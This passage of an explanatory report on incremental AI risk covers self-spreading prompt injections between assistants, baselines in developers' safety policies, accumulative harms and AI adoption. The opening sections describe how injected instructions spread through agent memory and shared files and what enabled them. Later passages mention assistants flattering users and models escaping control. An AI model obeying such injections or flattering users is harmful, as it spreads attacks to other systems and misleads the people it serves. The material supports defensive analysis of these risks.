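The number of infections each assistant caused also varied widely around the average. 53% of the infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. In one run, a single widely read file infected 14 assistants directly and led to 22 of the 30 infections. Many assistants reading the same file contributed as much to that outbreak as the instruction copying itself.

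Several features of the simulation favoured the attacker. All the assistants in a group used the same model, and the researchers had tuned the attack to that model. The software did not screen what assistants stored in memory and let them contact almost any public server. The main version of the attack depended on this server access, without which the instruction degraded each time an assistant copied it. Even with the access, the researchers needed about 4,000 trial runs to develop a working attack on GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped trying on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, so their failure does not show that Grok is immune.

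Simple defences looked promising. An ordinary classifier caught every infected memory from the main attack, though it also flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. Letting assistants contact only approved servers would block the main version of the attack. A few files cause much of the spread, so screening the most widely shared files first could prevent many infections with little effort. Wiping one assistant's memory is not enough, since the next infected file can infect it again.

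While training its own models, OpenAI found that its automated attacker had produced injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. It disclosed this in September 2026, as Cross (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. According to the Chinese trade outlet CBINEWS, the vulnerable models in the examples were GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, and OpenAI is training future models to resist such instructions.

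### What has happened outside the laboratory

Deployed systems provide good evidence that people plant injections where many agents will read them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that researchers counted 506 posts within 72 hours that contained injections aimed at AI readers on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This count does not show how many agents obeyed the injections. The Copilot flaw of 2025 showed that an attack on a commercial assistant could expose a company's files.

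The nearest case to self-spreading instructions in a deployed product seems to be a ChatGPT flaw called ZombieAgent. The security company Radware found that an attacker could use it to steal data, keep access to an account and spread like a worm. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December 2025, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*. This is evidence of a vulnerability in a real product, but not of an outbreak.

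There seems to be no public record of a self-spreading instruction causing a large outbreak among deployed agents, or of an outsider planting a harmful backdoor in a leading commercial model through its training data. This is only moderately reassuring, because an injection that leaves no trace in the agent's answer could go unreported, and a well-designed backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. But an outbreak that reached most assistants at many companies would be hard to miss.

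### How much do AI agents add to older attacks?

Phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal money or passwords, succeeds through repetition. In a trial at the University of California San Diego's hospitals, about 10% of staff clicked on a simulated phishing link in the first month. By the eighth month, more than half had clicked on at least one. OpenAI compares prompt injection to the constantly changing scams that target people. The company has said that some of these attacks on AI browsers may never be fully "solved", as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*.

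The incremental risk from an AI agent depends on whether it replaces a human reader or works alongside one. Suppose an office receives 1,000 fraudulent emails a year and its staff fall for 2% of them, causing 20 incidents. If an agent reads the mail instead and falls for 0.5%, there are 5 incidents, so the incremental risk is −15 incidents a year. If the staff and the agent both read everything, there could be as many as 25 incidents, for an incremental risk of +5. The incremental risk also depends on the harm per incident, because an agent with access to many accounts may do more damage than one deceived employee.

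Ordinary computer worms set a high baseline for speed. In January 2003, the Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 computers, most of them within ten minutes. No experiment with injected instructions has come close to that. But Slammer relied on one software bug, and Microsoft had released a fix for it six months earlier. Injection works because agents act on what they read, and developers cannot simply remove that behavior because agents need it to be useful.

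AI can also make ordinary worms more capable without any injected instructions. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) describes a laboratory worm that spread between devices, using AI to make decisions that human hackers normally make. Experts disagreed about how alarming it was.

Software supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with a product that many others install, are the closest precedent for poisoned documents. In 2020, about 18,000 customers of the American company SolarWinds installed an update that Russian intelligence had altered. The attackers then broke into roughly a hundred companies and nine federal agencies. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud compromised more than 500 packages in npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Both attacks reached many victims through trusted software, without deceiving an AI agent.

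AI agents add to this risk when they install software or follow a project's instructions without the checks a careful programmer would make. Poisoned training data may give outsiders an easier route, since they could publish documents on the open web instead of breaking into a supplier. But a developer can often fix a shared model or product for everyone at once. OpenAI could fix ZombieAgent centrally, whereas an employer has to train each employee separately, and some will still click on malicious links.

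Defenders can also reduce the damage from deceptions that succeed. OpenAI argues that companies should limit what a customer-service agent, human or AI, can do because someone will eventually mislead it. Such limits also lower *R* for self-spreading instructions. An assistant that can read messages from strangers but cannot send messages or change shared files has an *R* of zero through those channels, even if every injection succeeds.

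## Can small increases add up to a large total that nobody counts?

Risk can reach a dangerous level without compounding. If each new AI model adds a little risk, and assessors measure only the increase over the level already reached with the previous model, they will report a series of small increases but never the total. The choice of baseline can therefore matter more than whether the risk compounds.

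### Four places to start counting

Suppose two companies take turns releasing models. Expected harm was 10 units a year before modern AI and 14 at the end of 2023, and each release since then has added 2 units. Both companies have promised not to release a model that adds more than 5. The numbers are invented, and the table shows what the companies would report under four different baselines:

| Release | Expected harm | Added since before modern AI | Added since 2023 | Added since the company's last model | Added since the rival's latest model |
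|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2nd | 18 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 3rd | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10th | 34 | 24 | 20 | 4 | 2 |

The companies break their promise at the first release if the baseline is the world before modern AI, and at the third if it is the world in 2023. If the baseline is their own last model or the rival's latest, they never break it, even though expected harm after ten releases is more than three times what it was before modern AI.

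Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies do not consistently make clear which baseline they use. A "pre-AI" baseline leaves out modern systems, while a "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They warn that with a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the risks from all of them together become unacceptable. They want developers to state their baseline, publish more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it gets too high.

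Alaga and Chen count a world with 2023 technology as pre-AI, which merges two columns of the table. The difference between those columns may matter, since GPT-4 was already on sale in March 2023.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) warns of the same pattern, risk creep, but lists three problems with a baseline fixed at a past date. Such a baseline could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Developers might not be able to keep to it without industry-wide or international standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

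The last problem arises when the baseline is a past date, but not when it is a world without AI. If laboratory equipment has become cheaper since 2023, an assessor can imagine today's world with the cheaper equipment but without AI. This is harder than looking up old records, but it avoids attributing the equipment's effect on risk to AI.

The Forum writes that the small increases "compound", but risk creep can happen when they simply add up. A limit on single steps works better against compounding increases than against constant ones. Constant steps of 2 units would never break the 5-unit limit if the baseline were the rival's latest model. If each release instead raised expected harm by 10% of its current level, the steps would grow, and the fifteenth would break the limit even with that baseline.

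### What companies' rules allowed

Leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies on what they will do as their models become more dangerous. GovAI counted thirteen organisations with such frameworks in October 2025. It found that at least six of them took competitors' models into account, openly or by implication:

| Company | How rivals' models counted in October 2025 |
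|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. |
| OpenAI | It could lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones, but had to stay more protective than the rival. |
| Google DeepMind | It might relax security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. |
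| Meta | It treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. |
| Microsoft | It considered what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models. |
| Amazon | It considered what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models. |

Anthropic reasoned that once another developer had created the danger, lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. In that case it would acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. Its first policy, in 2023, had allowed something like this only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with governments.

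OpenAI added its clause in April 2025, reasoning that a rival's release could raise the baseline and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could achieve. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase severe harm, and to announce the adjustment publicly. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

Google DeepMind's reason was that some protections benefit society only if all the relevant companies adopt them. For example, guarding a model closely does little good if a thief can get an equally capable one elsewhere.

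GovAI suspects that competition is another reason, though none of the frameworks states it. Safeguards take time and money, so a company that keeps them may fall behind rivals that do not. But a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff.

Other industries seldom reason this way. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor has killed more passengers. The nearest precedent is virus research, where one more laboratory may add fairly little risk if several already work with the same virus. But those laboratories operate under strict outside supervision.

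### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The clause about lowering safeguards disappeared in the same rewrite. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect in July, gives the full reasoning. Anthropic argues that society should care about the combined risk from all developers. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research or benefit the public. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare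 for.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic will keep its existing protections against helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, but it does not promise to meet the stricter standards it recommends for the whole industry on its own.

Rivals' conduct can now also lead Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards. If Anthropic has a clear lead in building an AI that could automate AI research, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks. If all its competitors at that level have strong safeguards, it promises to match or exceed them. It makes no such promise if a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the case that worried GovAI. Anthropic has clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances,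 but it has not committed to doing so.

In that case, Anthropic could still argue for going ahead because its own models add little risk. It would have to publish a comparison with its competitors, explain the benefits of continuing, and describe what it had done to encourage regulation. If the argument played a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, would have to approve. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the industry's total.

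In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company was basically replacing hard commitments with arguments it finds reasonable, though he appreciated its honesty. Both the criticism and the credit seem fair. Under the old clause, the test was mainly whether Anthropic added only a small amount of risk. The new policy also requires the company to discuss the total risk, but Anthropic still decides whether its own argument is good enough.

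Anthropic keeps one fixed baseline, in a footnote. To judge whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, it suggests comparing the model with a world that has only the best models of 2023. Anthropic therefore judges whether a model is dangerous against a fixed date, but may use its competitors as the baseline when deciding whether to go ahead anyway. Using two baselines is reasonable as long as readers can tell which one supports which conclusion.

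The other companies' rules may change too. In September 2025 Google DeepMind had already removed a broader sentence that made its protections depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. In May 2026 OpenAI also published the Frontier Governance Framework, which it describes as applying parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026.

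### When would matching a weaker rival leave the total unchanged?

The argument for lowering safeguards assumes that the risk has levelled off. For example, a terrorist who already has one unguarded model may gain little from a second. GovAI examined when this would be true.

A company would first have to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and that the rival's safeguards are weaker. Published test results may exaggerate what a model can do, and developers keep some safeguards secret. Misjudging either could lead a company to weaken its protections when nothing had changed.

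Even with perfect information, deliberate misuse would stay the same only if would-be attackers knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. GovAI considers the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely.

Suppose 100 people want help with an attack. All of them know about a famous chatbot, but only 40 know about an obscure unguarded model and can run it. As long as the famous chatbot has good safeguards, only those 40 get help. If its developer drops the safeguards to match the obscure model, all 100 get help. Experiments by Jones and colleagues, in which a pair of models wrote insecure code far more often than either could alone, suggest that some of the original 40 would also become more dangerous.

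The argument works even less well for accidents, because they tend to increase with the number of users. Suppose a rival has 10 million users and gives seriously harmful medical advice to 5 in every million, while a larger company has 100 million users and harms 1 in every million. Together they harm 150 people. If the larger company lowers its standards to the rival's, the total rises to 550. The argument fails even if risk is linear rather than compounding, because each additional user of a badly protected model is one more person who may get bad advice.

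The argument is also weak when the danger is that humans lose control of a model. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping control, adding a second, independent model with the same chance nearly doubles the probability that at least one escapes. GovAI adds that several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour or exchange code, which would increase the total risk further.

GovAI expects the approach to erode safety standards even if companies assess one another perfectly. The least responsible developer can set the standard for everyone, either suddenly, when one company defects and the rest follow, or gradually, through risk creep. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits this only a little, because a company can remove most of its safeguards and still be more protective than a rival that has removed nearly all of its own.

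### Three developers and one catastrophe

Krueger argued in his post on marginal risk that, with only three to ten leading developers, each one's share of the total risk should be at least a tenth. Dividing a risk of human extinction by ten would not make it acceptable. A commenter replied with an example in which one developer adds much less than a tenth of the total.

Three developers each have an 80% chance of building a system powerful enough to kill everyone, independently of one another. Whichever system comes first decides the outcome, because a safe one would prevent dangerous ones from appearing later. The first system has a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe, whoever builds it. With *n* developers, the chance of catastrophe is:

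0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the latest developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.3% | 2.9 points |

The third developer can truthfully report that it adds only 2.9 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. The other two can say the same if each considers what would happen if it alone stopped. The three figures add up to less than 9 points, while that chance is 89.3%.

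Krueger accepted the correction and replied that dividing by the number of developers works better when the risk is smaller. This is right if the risks are independent. If three developers each have a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, they add 1, 0.99 and 0.98 percentage points, or about a third of the total each. But Krueger pointed out that developers use similar technology, so their risks are not independent. If they all rely on the same method and it has a 1% chance of being unsafe, the first developer may add the whole percentage point and the others nothing. Competition can instead increase the risk that later developers add, since more developers may mean more haste.

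The example treats all developers as equally dangerous, which some developers would dispute. Another commenter objected that people who build advanced AI mostly think they are improving the odds, and don't defend their work by saying it adds little risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), likewise rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, because the danger depends on how people build and govern AI.

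The same model can represent this view. Suppose the third developer is more careful, so its system would have a 70% chance of ending in catastrophe instead of 90%, and each developer is equally likely to be first. With all three developers, the chance of catastrophe is then about 83%, compared with 86.4% for only the first two. The careful developer's incremental risk is −3.7 points, so the world is safer if it joins the race.

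However, that benefit disappears if the extra competition makes the other two hurry and their systems' chance of ending in catastrophe rises from 90% to 96%. It also depends on the careful developer being right about its own system. Its rivals may all believe the same about theirs, and they can't all be more careful than average.

### Harm that no single company causes

A harm is overdetermined when it has more causes than were necessary to produce it. GovAI gives the example of a worker who developed cancer after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused it. Each mine's owner can say that the worker would have become ill anyway, because the other four were enough. All five are right, so this reasoning attributes no harm to any of the mines, and the total is zero even though together they caused the cancer. Some courts would still hold each owner liable.

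AI companies could get into the same position one step at a time. Suppose an attacker needs only one unguarded model, and having one available causes 10 units of expected harm. Company A drops its safeguards first and adds 10 units. Company B then drops its own and correctly reports that this adds nothing. When A later reviews its decision, it finds that restoring its safeguards would no longer help, because B's model is available. Neither company now adds any risk given the other's model, but the 10 units remain. Meta's rule requires that the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model, so neither model would count as critical.

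The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither shooter made a difference to whether he died, so judging each act separately implies that nobody harmed him. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it makes no difference by itself. To avoid blaming bystanders, he counted only the smallest group that would have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

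In the example of the three developers, the chance of catastrophe falls by 2.9 points if one developer stops, 17.3 if two stop, and 89.3 if all three stop. Each developer that joins adds less risk than the one before, so each additional one that stops removes more. A developer can therefore be right that pausing alone would achieve little, and a critic can also be right that the whole group's conduct is intolerable. These figures are a reason to prefer an agreement to a series of separate decisions.

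Parfit's argument shows that "we are doing nothing wrong" does not follow from "we make no difference". It leaves open what a developer should do if the others refuse to stop.

### Sharing out the total

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is a standard way to divide a joint total among the people who produced it. Each person's share is the average of what they add to the total across every order in which the contributors could have arrived.

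Suppose developer A alone would cause 30 units of expected harm, B alone would cause 10, and together they would cause 34. If A arrives first, it adds 30 and B adds 4. If B arrives first, it adds 10 and A adds 24. Averaged over the two orders, A adds 27 and B adds 7, which add up to 34.

The shares always add up to the total because the increments add up to it in every order. Contributors who play the same part get equal shares, and a contributor who never adds anything gets none. In the asbestos case, the second mine to expose the worker adds all the harm. Each mine comes second in a fifth of the possible orders, so each gets a fifth of the harm. The three developers get 29.8 points each, although two of them would add far less in the order they actually arrived.

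The Shapley value is useful for assigning responsibility, but it can mislead anyone who has to predict the effect of a decision. If a developer with a share of 29.8 points stops alone, the predicted reduction in risk is still only 2.9 points.

A company can also reduce its share by dividing itself. Suppose A and B could each cause the same harm alone, so each gets half. A then splits into two firms that are dangerous only together. B completes the harm in four of the six possible orders, and one of A's two firms does so in the other two. B's share therefore rises to two-thirds and the combined share of A's firms falls to one-third, although the danger is the same. Anyone who used the formula to assign blame would first have to decide who counts as a separate contributor.

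The calculation also gets long. Ten developers could have arrived in more than 3.6 million orders, and an assessor would need to estimate the harm for each of 1,024 combinations of developers, mostly by guessing.

### Smaller steps up the same hill

A single company could also stay under the limit by splitting a release into smaller ones, which was Krueger's complaint about smaller steps. A model that adds 6 units would break the 5-unit limit, but three successive versions that add 2 units each would pass, and the developer could publish them over the same few months.

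He also noted that the effect grows with the number of developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, it rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year, although no company raises it by more than 1% in any month.

The simplest reply is to use a fixed baseline. If each of the three versions is compared with the world before the first, the third comparison shows all 6 units, the sum of the increments. The total goes uncounted only when each version becomes the baseline for the next.

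Another reply is to limit how quickly risk can increase over time, as well as how much each step can add. Krueger suggested that a developer working alone might be allowed a certain increase in risk per month, but he had not seen anyone propose this. With several developers, the limit would have to apply to their combined increase, or the total would still grow with the number of developers.

Companies can also assess all their released models together. Anthropic plans to publish a report every three to six months that estimates the risk remaining, after safeguards, from all its publicly deployed models. Dividing a release into three would not keep any of its risk out of such a report. But the report focuses on one company's models, so two companies could still each find a modest risk without either estimating the combined risk.

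Smaller steps also have an advantage, because a developer that releases three modest versions instead of one large one has two chances to notice a problem before the last release. This helps only if the developer would stop after a bad sign, and if the harm appears quickly enough for the developer to notice it in time.

### Harm that builds up without an event

Some harms might accumulate without any release or accident that an assessor could identify. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh argued in *Philosophical Studies* in 2025 that AI could threaten humanity's survival in two ways. One is decisive, an abrupt catastrophe caused by a very powerful system. The other is accumulative, with many smaller disruptions gradually weakening society until it collapses from a shock it could once have survived. Since each disruption makes later ones more dangerous, this would be compounding risk and not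 just creep.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, apply a similar idea to everyday use. They imagine a person who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, so a reviewer who checked the replies one at a time would approve them all. But over many conversations, the assistant learns which explanations the person accepts and offers more of them, and the person finds it harder to consider alternatives.

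They call the resulting blind spot "trajectory neglect" and give three causes. Gradual change produces no striking event to draw attention. Its cause is also hard to establish, because isolation may lead a person to use an assistant more, and using it may make them more isolated. Finally, researchers have to decide what would count as harm, over what period and compared with what.

Evidence from social media supports parts of this argument. Li and colleagues cite work by William Brady and others, who found that people whose expressions of moral outrage won approval online were more likely to express outrage later. Another team found that the link between social media use and well-being was positive for some adolescents, negative for others and close to zero for the rest, so an overall average would hide the ones who were worse off.

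Studies of chatbots are shorter and their results are mixed. Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of conversations with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social interactions. Fang and colleagues assigned people to different kinds of chatbot use for four weeks and found that the assignment had no significant effects. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may already have differed from the others. A third study found that AI companions reduced loneliness for a short time after use.

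A study lasting a few weeks may be too short to show whether small effects add up. Suppose regular use made people 0.5% less likely each week to ask a friend for advice. After four weeks the decline would be about 2%, which a study could easily miss. After two years it would be about 41%. But if people adjusted after the first month, the decline would stay at about 2%, and the four-week results would be the same in both cases.

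Li and colleagues suggest that flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy might reinforce one another, but they treat this as a possibility to test and do not assume that repeated use is harmful. They give stronger reasons to pay attention to these effects than to be alarmed by them. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* goes a little further and treats widely used systems in critical domains as the most likely source of insidious cumulative harm, for instance through large-scale discrimination.

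Choosing a baseline is harder for harms like these than for a new model. Comparing users with non-users would miss any effect that reaches both, such as a general loss of trust in what people read. Comparing today with 2023 would include everything else that has changed since then. Comparing this month's assistant with last month's would nearly always show a very small difference, even if the difference from a world without assistants had become large.

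## Is waiting to adopt AI a safe baseline?

An organisation that decides not to adopt AI still has to deal with attackers, competitors and suppliers who use it, so its baseline risk can rise or fall while it waits. Comparing the risk of having AI next year with the risk of not having it today leaves out that change, and may make waiting look safe when it isn't.

### The argument that delay compounds risk

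In a 2026 white paper, *The Deferral Trap*, David Mussington, a former head of infrastructure security at the US cyber agency CISA, argues that caution about AI does harm that compounds. According to SC Media, he thinks attackers adopt useful tools as soon as they see an advantage, while defenders wait for procurement reviews. Staff learn to check an AI's work by using it, so an organisation that waits will have few people able to supervise the system it eventually buys. Meanwhile, other institutions will have written the standards it must follow. The lack of expertise is the main reason to call the harm compounding, because it gives the organisation a good excuse to postpone adoption again.

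Mussington's evidence is mostly about attackers. Chinese state-linked hackers entered American infrastructure and telephone networks, and hackers linked to Iran targeted industrial control systems. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Mussington notes that it found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system with no human help after the first prompt. These cases are good evidence that the danger is serious and growing, but they don't show that organisations that adopted AI suffered less.

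He wants "governed adoption", in which a person must approve important outputs, reviewers can trace each claim to its source, and records survive a change of system. His argument doesn't support rushing to buy AI without these safeguards.

British officials agree that the baseline is moving. In September 2026, Dave Chismon of the National Cyber Security Centre warned that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). The warning supports Mussington's account of the threat but weakens the case for his remedy, since adopting AI may slow the growth in risk less than he hopes.

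AI was also helping software makers find and fix flaws. In early November they were fixing hundreds in a single update, and experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). An office with no AI of its own becomes safer when it installs those updates, so other people's adoption can lower its baseline risk as well as raise it.

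Three weeks later, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. But the agency added that the attackers were exploiting no new kinds of weakness and that established security practices still worked. An organisation can therefore postpone adopting AI and spend the time fixing its old software. Adoption should have to be better than that alternative, not just better than doing nothing.

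### How much would waiting cost?

Suppose an organisation's expected harm is 10 units a year and grows by 20% a year without AI (the numbers are invented). After three years it will be:

10 × 1.2³ = 17.3

Adopting AI immediately adds 4 units a year through new errors and new openings for attackers. It also improves the organisation's defences, so the original 10 units grow by only 5% a year. After three years the harm is:

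10 × 1.05³ + 4 = 15.6

Adoption is then better than waiting. But if adoption slows the growth only to 15%, the result is 19.2 and waiting is better. The break-even growth rate is about 9.9%. No published study seems to have measured how much adopting AI slows the growth of an organisation's risk, so any confident answer relies on judgment.

The result also depends on whether one looks at the third year or at all three:

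| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 12.0 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 43.7 |
| Adopt, growth slows to 5% | 14.5 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 45.1 |
| Adopt, growth slows to 15% | 15.5 | 17.2 | 19.2 | 51.9 |

Even with growth at 5%, adoption does more harm in total over three years. It comes out ahead only in the fourth.

With growth at 15% instead of 20%, the yearly harm under adoption falls below that of waiting in the fifth year. Any permanent slowdown in growth will eventually outweigh any fixed increase in harm, so someone who looks far enough ahead can justify adopting almost anything. But neither the 20% trend nor the slowdown is likely to last that long, because attackers adapt to new defences and organisations replace old software.

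The risk of waiting also depends on the kind of AI. A system that searches an organisation's own software for flaws might well slow the growth of its cyber risk, but a chatbot that drafts memos would not, and it would add errors of its own. Mussington's argument is about defence against hackers, so it gives a hospital no particular reason to hurry to buy an AI that reads scans.

### Comparing AI with the people it would replace

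For a job like reading scans, the baseline is the people who do it now. Ideally, an assessor would count both their mistakes and the AI's, but often nobody knows the right answers. A court can't observe what a defendant held in jail would have done on release, and it may take years to find out that a supplier is bad.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, propose a method for such cases. They work at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. Their method looks for the difference in risk between the old process and the new one, on dimensions such as security, fairness and cost, without trying to estimate either total. It uses three kinds of comparison:

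- **Predictability:** give each system the same case repeatedly, or in different words, and see how much its answer changes.
- **Capability:** compare speed, test scores and agreement with human reviewers.
- **Interaction:** have the systems play simple games against each other, such as trying to change the other's mind, and score the results automatically.

Chen and colleagues tried the first two on an organisation that scores applications. Two reviewers score each application from 1 to 5 on several criteria, and a third steps in if their overall scores differ too much. The team tested an AI in place of one of the two reviewers. Its scores were stable when it repeated the task, but rewording an application affected them slightly more than it affected human scores. The AI agreed with human reviewers less than they agreed with each other, and its scores may have favoured large vendors. It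 saved time, but it could also leak data or follow an instruction hidden in an application.

Results like these are useful, but they don't show who is right. Suppose two people need a third reviewer for 10% of applications, and a person paired with an AI needs one for 18%. The organisation now knows that the AI judges differently and that it will have to pay for more third reviews, but not whether the AI is making new mistakes or catching ones people already made. Stable scores don't show that a reviewer is right either, because a reviewer who always favours large companies is consistent. The method also uses agreement between models as a sign of reliability, although models with correlated errors will agree when they are wrong.

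In the method's last stage, one system counts as better only if it is at least as good on every chosen dimension and better on at least one. Otherwise the two are incomparable. The case study stopped before this stage. An AI that is faster but less secure than a human reviewer would presumably be incomparable with the reviewer, so the organisation would have to decide for itself how much security to give up for speed.

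Chen and colleagues assume that the human process is tolerable and that the AI brings no new kind of risk that overwhelms existing safeguards. Much of the critics' disagreement is with the second assumption. A comparison inside one office also can't show what would happen if a hundred offices used the same AI reviewer, or how the human baseline would change over the next three years.

### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

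Driverless cars are easier to assess, because police records show how often people crash. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. By June 2026 the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is 82% fewer, or about 182 crashes instead of the 1,023 expected at the human rate, so the incremental risk was roughly −841 injury crashes.

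This is the company's own analysis, but it uses public data that others can check. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that people don't report to the police. That allowance doesn't explain the gap, because crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%, and Waymo makes no such allowance for those.

Waymo cites a separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles in general and 90% fewer than the newest ones. This partly addresses the objection that the average human driver is a low standard because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars.

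However, the crash comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has not driven enough freeway miles. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard" and banned it, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

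Nobody was hurt, and Waymo reported no collisions. But Waymo had already paused the rides once after similar incidents in May, and the cars kept entering closures after it made changes and resumed the rides (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

The good record and the ban are compatible, partly because they concern different roads and partly because a fleet can have few crashes on average and still have a fault in nearly every car. Waymo's cars run similar software, so their errors are correlated, and a closure that confuses one car may confuse another. In June the company recalled almost 3,800 vehicles, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Robotaxis Pulled From Freeways Indefinitely* (2026).

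A shared failure would have to cause an injury crash in more than a fifth of those 3,800 vehicles to cancel out the 841 injury crashes the cars avoided. Construction closures are very unlikely to do that. A bad software update or a hacker who gained control of the fleet conceivably could. Past crash rates are little help in estimating the chance of an event that has never happened.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software changes constantly, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles that older versions drove. He considers human drivers a reasonable first standard but thinks a company that wants to expand should be "magnitudes safer". A good reason for this stricter standard is that a fault shared across a fleet can hurt more people as the fleet grows.

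Shared software also made the response quicker. Waymo took all its driverless cars off the freeways within a day, which no regulator could do with careless human drivers. Passengers could still get rides because there were still human drivers.

### What an organisation can gain by waiting

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes a 2017 model of the choice between allowing driverless cars early and waiting for better ones. In the model, introducing the cars when they were only slightly better than human drivers could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. Waiting did about as well only if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, which RAND's researchers thought implausible.

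Waymo's record makes it look more plausible that a small deployment could teach a company much of what it would learn from a large one. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and Waymo reached its 82% reduction in injury crashes after driving less than 0.01% of that. The comparison with RAND is imperfect, because RAND counted deaths across the country, while Waymo measures injury crashes in cities with little snow and has too few miles to assess deaths separately.

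Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, builds a model around this middle option. Tewari, an investor, has a company choose between installing AI now, running a pilot, and waiting. Here is an invented example that follows his equations. Installation costs $8 million, which the company can't recover. AI is worth $4 million to it this year and will be worth either $6 million or $14 million next year, with equal probability. If the company installs a system now, it will capture only a quarter of next year's improvement. A pilot costs $2 million and teaches the staff enough to make next year's AI worth 50% more:

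| Choice today | Gain if AI improves a little | Gain if AI improves a lot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install | $0.5m | $2.5m | $1.5m |
| Wait | $0 | $6m | $3m |
| Pilot | −$1m | $11m | $5m |

Waiting is better than installing now because the company can still decide not to buy. The pilot is better than both because the staff learn something while the company keeps that choice open. But if the company could upgrade the system fully at no extra cost, installing now would be the best option, worth $6 million on average.

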